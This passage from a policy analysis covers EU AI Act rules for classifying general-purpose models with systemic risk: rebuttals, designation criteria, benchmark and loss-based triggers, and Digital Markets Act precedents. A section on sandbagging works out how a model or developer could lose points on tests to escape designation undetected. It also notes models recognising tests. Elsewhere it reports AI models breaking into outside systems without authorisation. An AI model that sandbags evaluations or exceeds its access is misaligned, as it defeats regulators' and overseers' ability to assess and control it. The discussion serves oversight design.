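The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A new model that only matches the most advanced models of two years ago can therefore stay out of the class if its developer files a convincing rebuttal.

Removing an old model from the systemic-risk category is much harder, because the Act has no explicit procedure for a model that entered through the compute presumption and then became outdated. Suppose a developer notified a leading model in late 2025 and had no grounds for a rebuttal, and that by 2028 the model is far behind. Its training compute is still above 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption still applies. Article 52(2) ties the developer's arguments to the original notification, and Article 52(5) allows requests for reassessment only from developers whose models the Commission designated. Releasing an update under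 a new name doesn't help, because it still counts as the same model.

The Commission may consider information that a developer submits after the notification, and its decision on a rebuttal may set conditions for a future reassessment. This gives developers a reason to file even a weak rebuttal, since the Commission could reject it and still offer a way out of the classification later.

Whether age alone should be enough to exempt a model depends on what the rules are for. An attacker who can use a stronger model gains little from an older one, and a regulator with fewer old models to supervise can concentrate on new ones. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2028. Newer models will presumably have safeguards, while the Act would no longer require the exempt model's developer to maintain any, so the old model could become the easiest to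 misuse. A law aimed at a fixed level of danger should therefore exempt an old model only on evidence that it is below that level.

### An inefficient model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A hypothetical company plans to train a general-purpose language model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its methods are two years out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with current methods could build an equally capable model with one thirty-sixth of the compute, or 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If it improves threefold a year, the developer would need 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both amounts are well below the EU threshold.

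The company has trained three small models in the same way, using 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. They score 31%, 40% and 49% on a broad set of benchmarks, so each tenfold increase in compute adds nine points. The planned model would use about 12 times (10^1.08) as much compute as the largest of them, which gives a forecast of 49 + 9 × 1.08, or about 59%. The leading models score 90%. Even if the gain for each tenfold increase doubled above 10^24 FLOP, the new model would reach only 68%.

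This is a good start for a rebuttal. The gap is wide, the outdated methods are a specific characteristic that explains it, and the compute is only 20% above the figure. To make the case convincing, the company should test the leading models under the same conditions as its own and report the results for dangerous skills separately. It should also test a version of its model that has not learned to refuse requests, because a low score on weapons questions might otherwise show only that the safeguards work.

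The forecast's main weakness is that it covers only pre-training. If reasoning training added 29 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o1, the company's model would rise from 59% to 88%, almost level with the leaders. The Commission would have good reason to reject a forecast that leaves out any later training the company plans.

A single strong skill could also defeat the rebuttal. A model might score 59% overall and still match the leaders in virology, for instance because its developer trained it on an unusual amount of biological text. The guidelines don't specify whether one such skill is enough for a model to count as having high-impact capabilities. Since the class exists to control large-scale risks, the Commission could reasonably decide that it is. The rebuttal could also fail if the company had compared its model with last year's leaders, or had tested it without the search and coding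 tools that customers will get.

If the company has only a forecast, the Commission would probably be right to wait for the final scores. The company could file the forecast with its notice, meet the duties during training and send in the final scores when it has them. If the model scores about 59% after all planned training, and no dangerous skill stands out, the Commission should accept the rebuttal. The exemption would then come around the time of release, which wouldn't save the company any work during training but would spare it years of monitoring and reporting.

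An exemption holds only while the facts that justified it remain true. If the company later plans reasoning training that would raise the score to 88%, it has to notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The Commission can also reverse it if the original evidence turns out to have been substantially incomplete or misleading.

More simply, the company could train on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. The run would then take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving 4 × 10^23 for later training, and there would be no presumption to rebut. For a weak model this close to the threshold, a slightly shorter run may well be less of a burden than the procedure.

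### Models kept for internal use

The Act's duties apply to a "provider", meaning a company that places a model on the EU market. A company can have these duties without releasing its model, because the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing on the market. Internal use counts if the company uses the model in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU would presumably count.

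The EU AI Act is less clear about other internal use. Recital 97 generally exempts purely internal processes but says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles don't contain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes the research exclusion but does not say that models with systemic risk are always covered.

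This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš argues that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. A legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues instead that the Act has a structural gap because its definitions assume a finished model on the market, though it accepts that there is room for interpretation.

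The case for early coverage is strong if the developer plans to release the model eventually. The duty to notify can start before training does, which would make no sense if the Act applied only to models already on the market. The question is harder for a research model that the company never intends to release. Such a model may write code for the company's products or generate training data for its public models, and one could call that work essential to a service. But almost everything a company does internally supports its products in some way, so a broad reading of "essential" would leave almost nothing of the exemption.

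A drafter can avoid this dispute by attaching duties to training or to any use of the model, including internal use. California's definition of a frontier developer already depends on training compute and does not require a release. According to the commentary on 虎嗅网, an Illinois law also names development as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin with deployment.

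### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to decide on rebuttals since 2 August 2025. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines began a year later. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set up an enforcement team of 38 people. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

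The office prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. The office moved beyond talks after only three weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, writes Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. More than 30 companies received requests, according to 虎嗅网, but the Commission has not published a full list.

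OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions from the EU AI Office about the summer's incidents, which included the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

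By early October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Its workload is likely to grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the compute threshold by the end of 2028. A team of 38 would then have roughly three to eight of these models per person, and it also has to supervise general-purpose models below the threshold. The office is still working out its testing methods, and the Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk.

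No rebuttal under Article 52(2) appears to be public. The Commission's FAQ explains how to contest a classification but mentions no cases. Developers submit their documents confidentially, so the Commission may have received or even decided rebuttals without outsiders knowing.

The Commission also seems not to have published its list of models with systemic risk yet. Article 52(6) requires it to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. The Commission's pages on Article 52 and on the guidelines don't link to a list, nor does its press release on the start of enforcement. The AI Office must have at least an internal working list, since it knew which developers should get the extra questions.

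Even a complete list would not show which rebuttals had succeeded, because an exempt model would be absent, just like a model below the compute threshold or one whose developer had failed to notify. Rivals and researchers could not check whether the Commission was treating similar models alike, and later developers could not learn what evidence had been enough. A drafter should therefore require the deciding body to publish every exemption with a summary of its reasons, leaving out trade secrets.

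## Designating models on capability grounds

A rebuttal can only remove a model from the systemic-risk class. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP normally enters the class only if the European Commission designates it, and the Commission then bears the burden of proof.

### The power and its limits

In the text on the European Commission's website, Article 52(4) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision.

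Article 90(1) lets the panel issue an alert when a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (point (a)) or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (point (b)). Article 52(4) cites only point (a), although point (b) is closer to what a designation decides. The omission matters little in the EU, because the Commission can treat any alert as a reason to act on its own initiative. Where the deciding body lacks that power, drafters should cite both grounds.

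A model below the compute figure can also enter the class without a designation, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission's summary of Article 52 indicates that the developer must then report this within two weeks. But the Act leaves the measurement of capabilities to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the Commission does not appear to have fixed a test or a passing score. Until it does, a developer can plausibly argue that it didn't know its model qualified.

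A developer must wait six months after the Commission designates its model before requesting a reassessment. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Evidence that other models have overtaken this one would presumably count, but a complaint that the original tests were flawed would not, and the developer would have to take that to the EU courts. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to apply again. For example, if a model were designated on 1 March 2027, its developer could apply on 1 September, and if the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December, the developer could apply again on 1 June 2028.

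No designation under Article 52(4) appears to be public as of early December 2026, but outsiders can't rule out a confidential designation without seeing the Commission's list of models with systemic risk.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must base a designation on the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Criterion (a) is the number of parameters, (b) is the quality or size of the training data, and (c) is the training compute, or proxies such as cost, training time and energy use. These three overlap heavily because the number of parameters and the size of the training data largely determine the compute. Only data quality adds separate information, and it is the hardest of these for outsiders to measure.

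Criterion (d) covers the kinds of input and output a model handles, and allows a separate state-of-the-art threshold for each. A model that works with biological sequences could therefore qualify by matching the best biology models, even if it writes poorly. Criterion (e), the only one that measures ability directly, covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

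The last two criteria concern reach. Under (f), the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That threshold is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses. But reaching it only establishes criterion (f), whereas training with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption about the whole classification. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, with no threshold.

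Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria and doesn't require a model to meet a minimum number of them. The Commission could add a specific test to the annex by delegated act. For now, the Commission has wide discretion, and developers have little basis for predicting its decisions.

### Turning benchmarks into one score

Three of the external studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) released in 2025 propose ways to make these criteria more specific, though they do not represent the Commission's position. The most detailed proposal for measuring capability, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), combines several benchmark results into one score and compares it with the score of a reference model.

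The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the columns rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that sum as general capability. The formula is:

Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

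Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of the models in the table, sᵢ measures the spread of their results, and wᵢ is the weight from the analysis. Dividing by sᵢ keeps a benchmark from dominating merely because its results vary more widely.

The study's example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten-choice exam questions from many subjects, GPQA Diamond has very hard science questions, MATH level 5 has competition mathematics, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

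The regulator writes each result as a fraction and multiplies the GPQA Diamond result by 3.27, MMLU-Pro by 2.60, MATH level 5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98. It then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.99. A hypothetical model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA Diamond, 50% on MATH level 5 and 90% on HumanEval would score 1.14 and have high-impact capabilities. If it got 45% on GPQA Diamond instead, it would score 0.97, just below the threshold.

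The study proposes testing in stages to save work. A model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next cutoffs are 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Only models that pass these would take the expensive tests, which involve repairing real software or building machine-learning systems. The percentages are illustrative. The study suggests $1,000 or three days of one skilled person's time per benchmark as a guide to what is too expensive.

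Comparing a model's weighted benchmark score with a reference score is cheap and predictable, but the weights reflect differences among the models compared, not how dangerous each skill is. A model with exceptional knowledge of virology but mediocre mathematics could therefore fall below the reference score. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a set of benchmarks can only detect the abilities it covers. Their method suits the EU's general standard of matching the most advanced models, but a law aimed at biological weapons would need a separate test with its own cutoff.

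### What happens when models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark becomes useless for comparing leading models once they all get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores can't rise much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

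The benchmarks in the JRC basket are also becoming saturated. In May 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. They considered GPQA Diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on it that November, and leading models now solve almost all MATH level 5 problems. A model that scores at least 95% on all four benchmarks must have a total between 4.39 and 4.90, which leaves a range of about 0.5 to distinguish the strongest models.

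The study's remedy is to review the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. It would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, which the regulator could lower to allow for faulty questions. This rule for dropping benchmarks is too slow, because GPT-4.1's score on MMLU was still more than three points below a ceiling of 93.5% when the benchmark had little left to measure. Replacing a benchmark also changes the formula, so a score of 0.99 from one version can't be compared with a score from the next until the regulator has retested the reference model.

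An index can reduce this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for their estimates of efficiency gains. In simplified form, a model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. With a = 0.1, a model at 150 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. As long as some models have been tested on both, the regulator can drop the easier benchmark and keep the same scale.

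The estimates are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the cutoff were 153, the model would be in the class based on the central estimate but not based on the lower end of the interval. Since the public body bears the burden of proof for a designation, it should probably use the lower end, and the law should require this.

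Different versions of an index may also be incompatible. Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI with many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. A law that named "the ECI" without specifying a version would let each side choose whichever version suited it.

### Adding safety benchmarks and reach

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model below the frontier in general ability may still help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, and that general benchmarks rarely test for this. Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that combines a capability threshold with tests for specific harms. The EU's code of practice provides four categories for these tests: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and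 loss of control.

Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey that lists 144 safety benchmarks, but many cover narrow topics or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are more mature than those in most fields, while manipulation tests are at an early stage.

To limit costs, Vanschoren would run the demanding safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This weakens the original argument, because a general chatbot of average ability with unusual knowledge of pathogens meets neither condition, so nobody would run those tests on it. A short screening test for each of the four risks, applied to every model above a low compute threshold, would catch most such models.

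Many safety benchmarks also measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for rebuttal, so accepting them here would be inconsistent. A bad result should therefore count in favour of designation, but a good result should not count against it unless the testers first removed the model's refusals.

Reach concerns a different kind of harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias. If a model changes the mind of one user in a hundred on a political question, it changes 100 minds with 10,000 users and 500,000 with 50 million. The model doesn't have to be especially capable. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, though reach alone is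 unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Under one proposal, developers above certain thresholds would report monthly user numbers for both apps and the programming interfaces through which other companies' software uses a model. These numbers are easier to audit than a capability test. The approach works poorly for models with freely downloadable parameters, because people who run their own copy don't register with the developer.

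It is uncertain whether reach alone can justify a designation in the EU. Under Recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact due to its reach. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Since an article outweighs a recital, designating a widely used model that lacks those capabilities would be open to challenge. A drafter who wants to regulate mass influence should probably create a separate class for it, with duties that address bias, because duties written for biological weapons would do little to limit that influence.

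### Pretraining loss or a capability index

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that would need no benchmark questions if they relied on loss alone. Pachocki (2026) calls the measure perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, but the published figures are for its logarithm, log-perplexity, which is the same as pretraining loss. The loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69.

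*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss has two advantages over the other measures. Developers can record it before reinforcement learning begins, and a cutoff keeps its meaning when pretraining becomes more efficient, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort put into it.

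Kaplan replied that loss is a good research tool but a poor limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the comparisons behind this reply, using Anthropic's version of the ECI. The last two columns below add invented cutoffs to show how each measure would work as a trigger.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Covered if loss is below 0.89 | Covered if index is above 140 |
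|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |

The two triggers give different results for three of the four models, and the loss trigger covers GPT-4.5 but misses the more capable o1 and o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect, as all three had a loss of 0.279 but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

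Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI measured its loss on part of its own codebase. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 down to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, so a cutoff of 0.70 on the raw figures would cover every Claude model and none of OpenAI's.

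A developer could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Kaplan adds that a worse loss does a company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't choose models by their loss, whereas a worse result on a broad index usually means a worse product. However, a company can sell a strong model and still get a poor index result by testing it badly.

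Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as one part of a larger regime, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside a capability index and other tests. A sensible designation clause would let either loss or the index trigger a review. In the table, this would select o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 but not GPT-4o. A developer that manipulated its model's loss would avoid only the early review, because the index would still apply after training.

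### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

A general index omits several of the most worrying abilities, including the ability to automate AI research, which could speed up the development of even stronger models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress partly by how long its test tasks take human experts. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to such research are also getting harder to measure.

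Longer tasks add to the difficulty of testing capabilities. To test whether a model can do a month of human work, evaluators need tasks of that length and people to attempt them. Twenty tasks of 150 hours, each attempted by three experts, would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The model may be obsolete before the results are ready.

Judgment is also difficult to test, because no program can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they continued to improve rapidly on coding and similar tasks. A regulator that tested only coding would therefore overestimate how much research these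 models could do alone. It would underestimate how much they already help if it tested only judgment.

The evidence may also be secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. A regulator can demand confidential information, but if it also keeps its reasons secret, other developers can't learn from its decision what level of capability leads to designation.

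These difficulties affect exemptions more than designations. One convincing success can be enough to designate a model, but exempting it requires evidence that it can't do more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that few tests can still provide such evidence and suggests trying models on problems that nobody has solved. Solving one would strongly support designation, but a failure would do little to justify an exemption, since most people would fail too.

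### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Two Chinese models show how a designation might have worked. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason, in January 2025. According to the company's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies training compute of 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU figure of 10^25. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training. Even if the true total were twice as high, R1 would be below the EU figure.

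Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold, so the compute presumption covered it. The presumption did not cover DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher in DeepSeek's tests, with 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 73.3% and 51.1% for Llama.

Under Annex XIII, the evidence would have looked like this:

| Criterion | Evidence in early 2025 | Effect on the case |
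|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion, with 37 billion in use per token | Weak support |
| (b) Data | 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3.1 | Weak support |
| (c) Compute | About 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 | Against |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text only | Neutral |
| (e) Benchmarks | V3 ahead of GPT-4o, R1 close to o1 | Strong support for R1 |
| (f) Business users | No public count for the EU | Unknown |
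| (g) End-users | Top free app in Apple's US store within days of R1's release | Some support |

The case would have depended on criterion (e), and the choice of reference model determines whether V3 meets it. The formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues can give a rough comparison if the mathematics and coding tests that DeepSeek ran are substituted for MATH level 5 and HumanEval. V3 beat GPT-4o by 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 9.2 on GPQA Diamond, 15.6 in mathematics and 2.1 in coding. This puts it about 0.8 above the reference score, so it clearly qualifies when GPT-4o is the reference.

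But OpenAI had already released o1, and the Act's standard is comparison with the most advanced models. DeepSeek reports that o1 scored 75.7% on GPQA Diamond and 96.4% in mathematics, while V3 scored 59.1% and 90.2%. V3 is about 0.7 behind o1 on those two tests, so it fails the standard. R1 scored 71.5% and 97.3%, only 0.12 behind o1, and matched o1 on harder mathematics and on repairing software. The Commission would have had a good case for designating R1 but a poor one for designating V3.

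It could not have acted at that time, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only on 2 August 2025. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 86% on GPQA Diamond, and the original R1 was far behind. An update in May had raised R1 to 81%, which would have made the decision close. The Act also gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, so even a prompt designation would have had little immediate effect.

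### Sandbagging and late decisions

A developer that wants to avoid designation has a reason to make its model score badly, and the model may not have to lose many points. Suppose a model's true score under the JRC formula is 1.10 and the cutoff is 0.99. The smallest drop that would avoid designation is 3.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the largest weight. That benchmark has 198 questions, so the model would need to give seven more wrong answers. For a model that gets half the questions right, chance variation is about 3.6 points, so a regulator could not detect the deliberate drop from the result alone.

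Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from deliberately scoring low, because a low score makes the product look weak. They would also forbid developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator used the developer's stated method and got a substantially better result, the regulator's result would take precedence.

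That last rule is the most useful, but the regulator should also be free to use better methods. It can buy access as an ordinary customer and test the version that the public gets, so the developer doesn't know which requests are tests. It can also use unpublished questions. When a model may be hiding an ability, auditors can train it further to bring the ability out, which Larsen and colleagues recommend for detecting deliberate concealment.

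Further training also helps when the model itself holds back on tests, which reputation does nothing to prevent. A model has to recognise a test before it can hold back on it, though recognising one doesn't mean it will. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored highest of the four Claude models in a recent comparison for recognising that it was being tested. Regulators should therefore require developers to provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so that it can be trained further. If a developer declines without explanation, regulators should treat that as evidence for designation.

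Delay weakens designation even when testing is done honestly. The Commission has to notice a model, obtain information, test it and write a decision that can withstand a legal challenge. Meanwhile, the best models improve. Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index in June 2026, and by early December the best public Claude scored 179.4. A model that matched the frontier in June would be 9.5 points behind by then, a larger gap than the one between o1 and o3. The law should compare a model with the frontier at the time of the model's release. Otherwise, a developer could escape designation by prolonging the investigation.

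If a developer publishes a model's parameters, as DeepSeek did with V3, a later designation can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies. To identify such models earlier, a law could set a second, lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, and require developers to submit a short set of test results before releasing any model above it. V3 would have been well above that threshold. The deciding body could then provisionally designate a model whose results exceed the reference score. The provisional designation would expire on a set date if the body had not completed the full assessment.

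### A list of traits instead of a reference model

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, uses capability as grounds for a ban. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

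Unlike the EU's standard, a list of traits doesn't depend on what other models can do, so a dangerous system doesn't become exempt when a stronger one appears. A regulator also doesn't have to choose a reference model. But most abilities come in degrees. A hypothetical ban on systems that can "contribute to AI research" would cover a model that runs a laboratory as well as the models already in everyday use that correct researchers' code.

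A mistaken designation in the EU leads to unnecessary testing and reporting, which the developer can ask the Commission to end, while a mistaken classification under a ban removes a harmless product from the market. Broader traits and heavier penalties therefore require more precise tests. A workable rule would set a measured level for each trait, such as completing a specified research project without human help, and would use lower levels to trigger evaluation instead of prohibition.

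## What designation powers achieved in digital markets and finance

No rebuttal or designation of an AI model under the EU AI Act is public yet, so the best evidence on how such clauses work comes from older laws. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 combines numeric thresholds, rebuttal and designation much as the AI Act does, and shares some of its wording. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council has been able to designate large financial companies since 2010.

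### The Digital Markets Act's thresholds

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for gatekeepers, large companies that run services such as app stores and search engines, which other businesses depend on to reach customers. Gatekeepers must, for example, let users move their data to a rival service. The European Commission can fine gatekeepers that break the rules up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

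Article 3(1) of the Digital Markets Act sets qualitative criteria for a gatekeeper, and Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each criterion. The General Court (2024), which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, lists the thresholds in its judgment on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

| Requirement in words | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
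| Important gateway between businesses and customers | At least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that crosses the Digital Markets Act's quantitative thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Under Article 3(5), the company can attach a rebuttal to its notification. The Commission can reject a weak rebuttal within the same 45 working days or open a market investigation if the rebuttal is strong. Under Article 3(8), the Commission can also use a market investigation to designate a company that falls below the thresholds but meets the Act's qualitative criteria.

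This is structure (a), except that the presumption applies only when a company meets several numerical thresholds at once, so more cases are left to designation. A company that meets them all can rebut the presumption more easily than the table suggests, because it only has to disprove one of the three requirements.

### How often rebuttals succeed

In September 2023 the Commission designated six companies for 22 services. It immediately accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It investigated four others, for Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and accepted them all on 12 February 2024. Later that year it designated Booking.com but did not designate the social network X or the advertising services of X and TikTok.

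By the end of 2024, 33 services had met the DMA's thresholds, and 10 of them (30%) had avoided designation through rebuttal. That is a high share for a procedure the DMA reserves for exceptional cases. The success rate among rebuttals was even higher, because companies seem not to have contested most of the other 23.

The reasons are best documented for Edge, because Opera, the Norwegian maker of a rival browser, went to court over it. Opera argued that Windows users have to go through Edge to download any other browser, no matter how few of them keep using it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). On 2 September 2026 the General Court rejected the challenge. According to its press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers. It could also take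 into account that Edge runs on the Blink browser engine, which gives Microsoft less control over the service. Bing is similarly small next to Google's search engine, and iMessage is much less popular in Europe than WhatsApp.

ByteDance made the same kind of comparison for TikTok and lost. The company pointed out that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, that many TikTok users also used rival platforms, and that ByteDance's market value came mainly from China. But TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. The General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a summary of the ruling, adds that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram and that young users spent more time on it than on other networks.

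These cases suggest that pointing to a larger rival works only when the gap is very wide. The hypothetical AI developer whose model scores 59% when the leaders score 90% would have the right kind of argument, but a developer whose model scores 80% probably would not.

### The standard of proof

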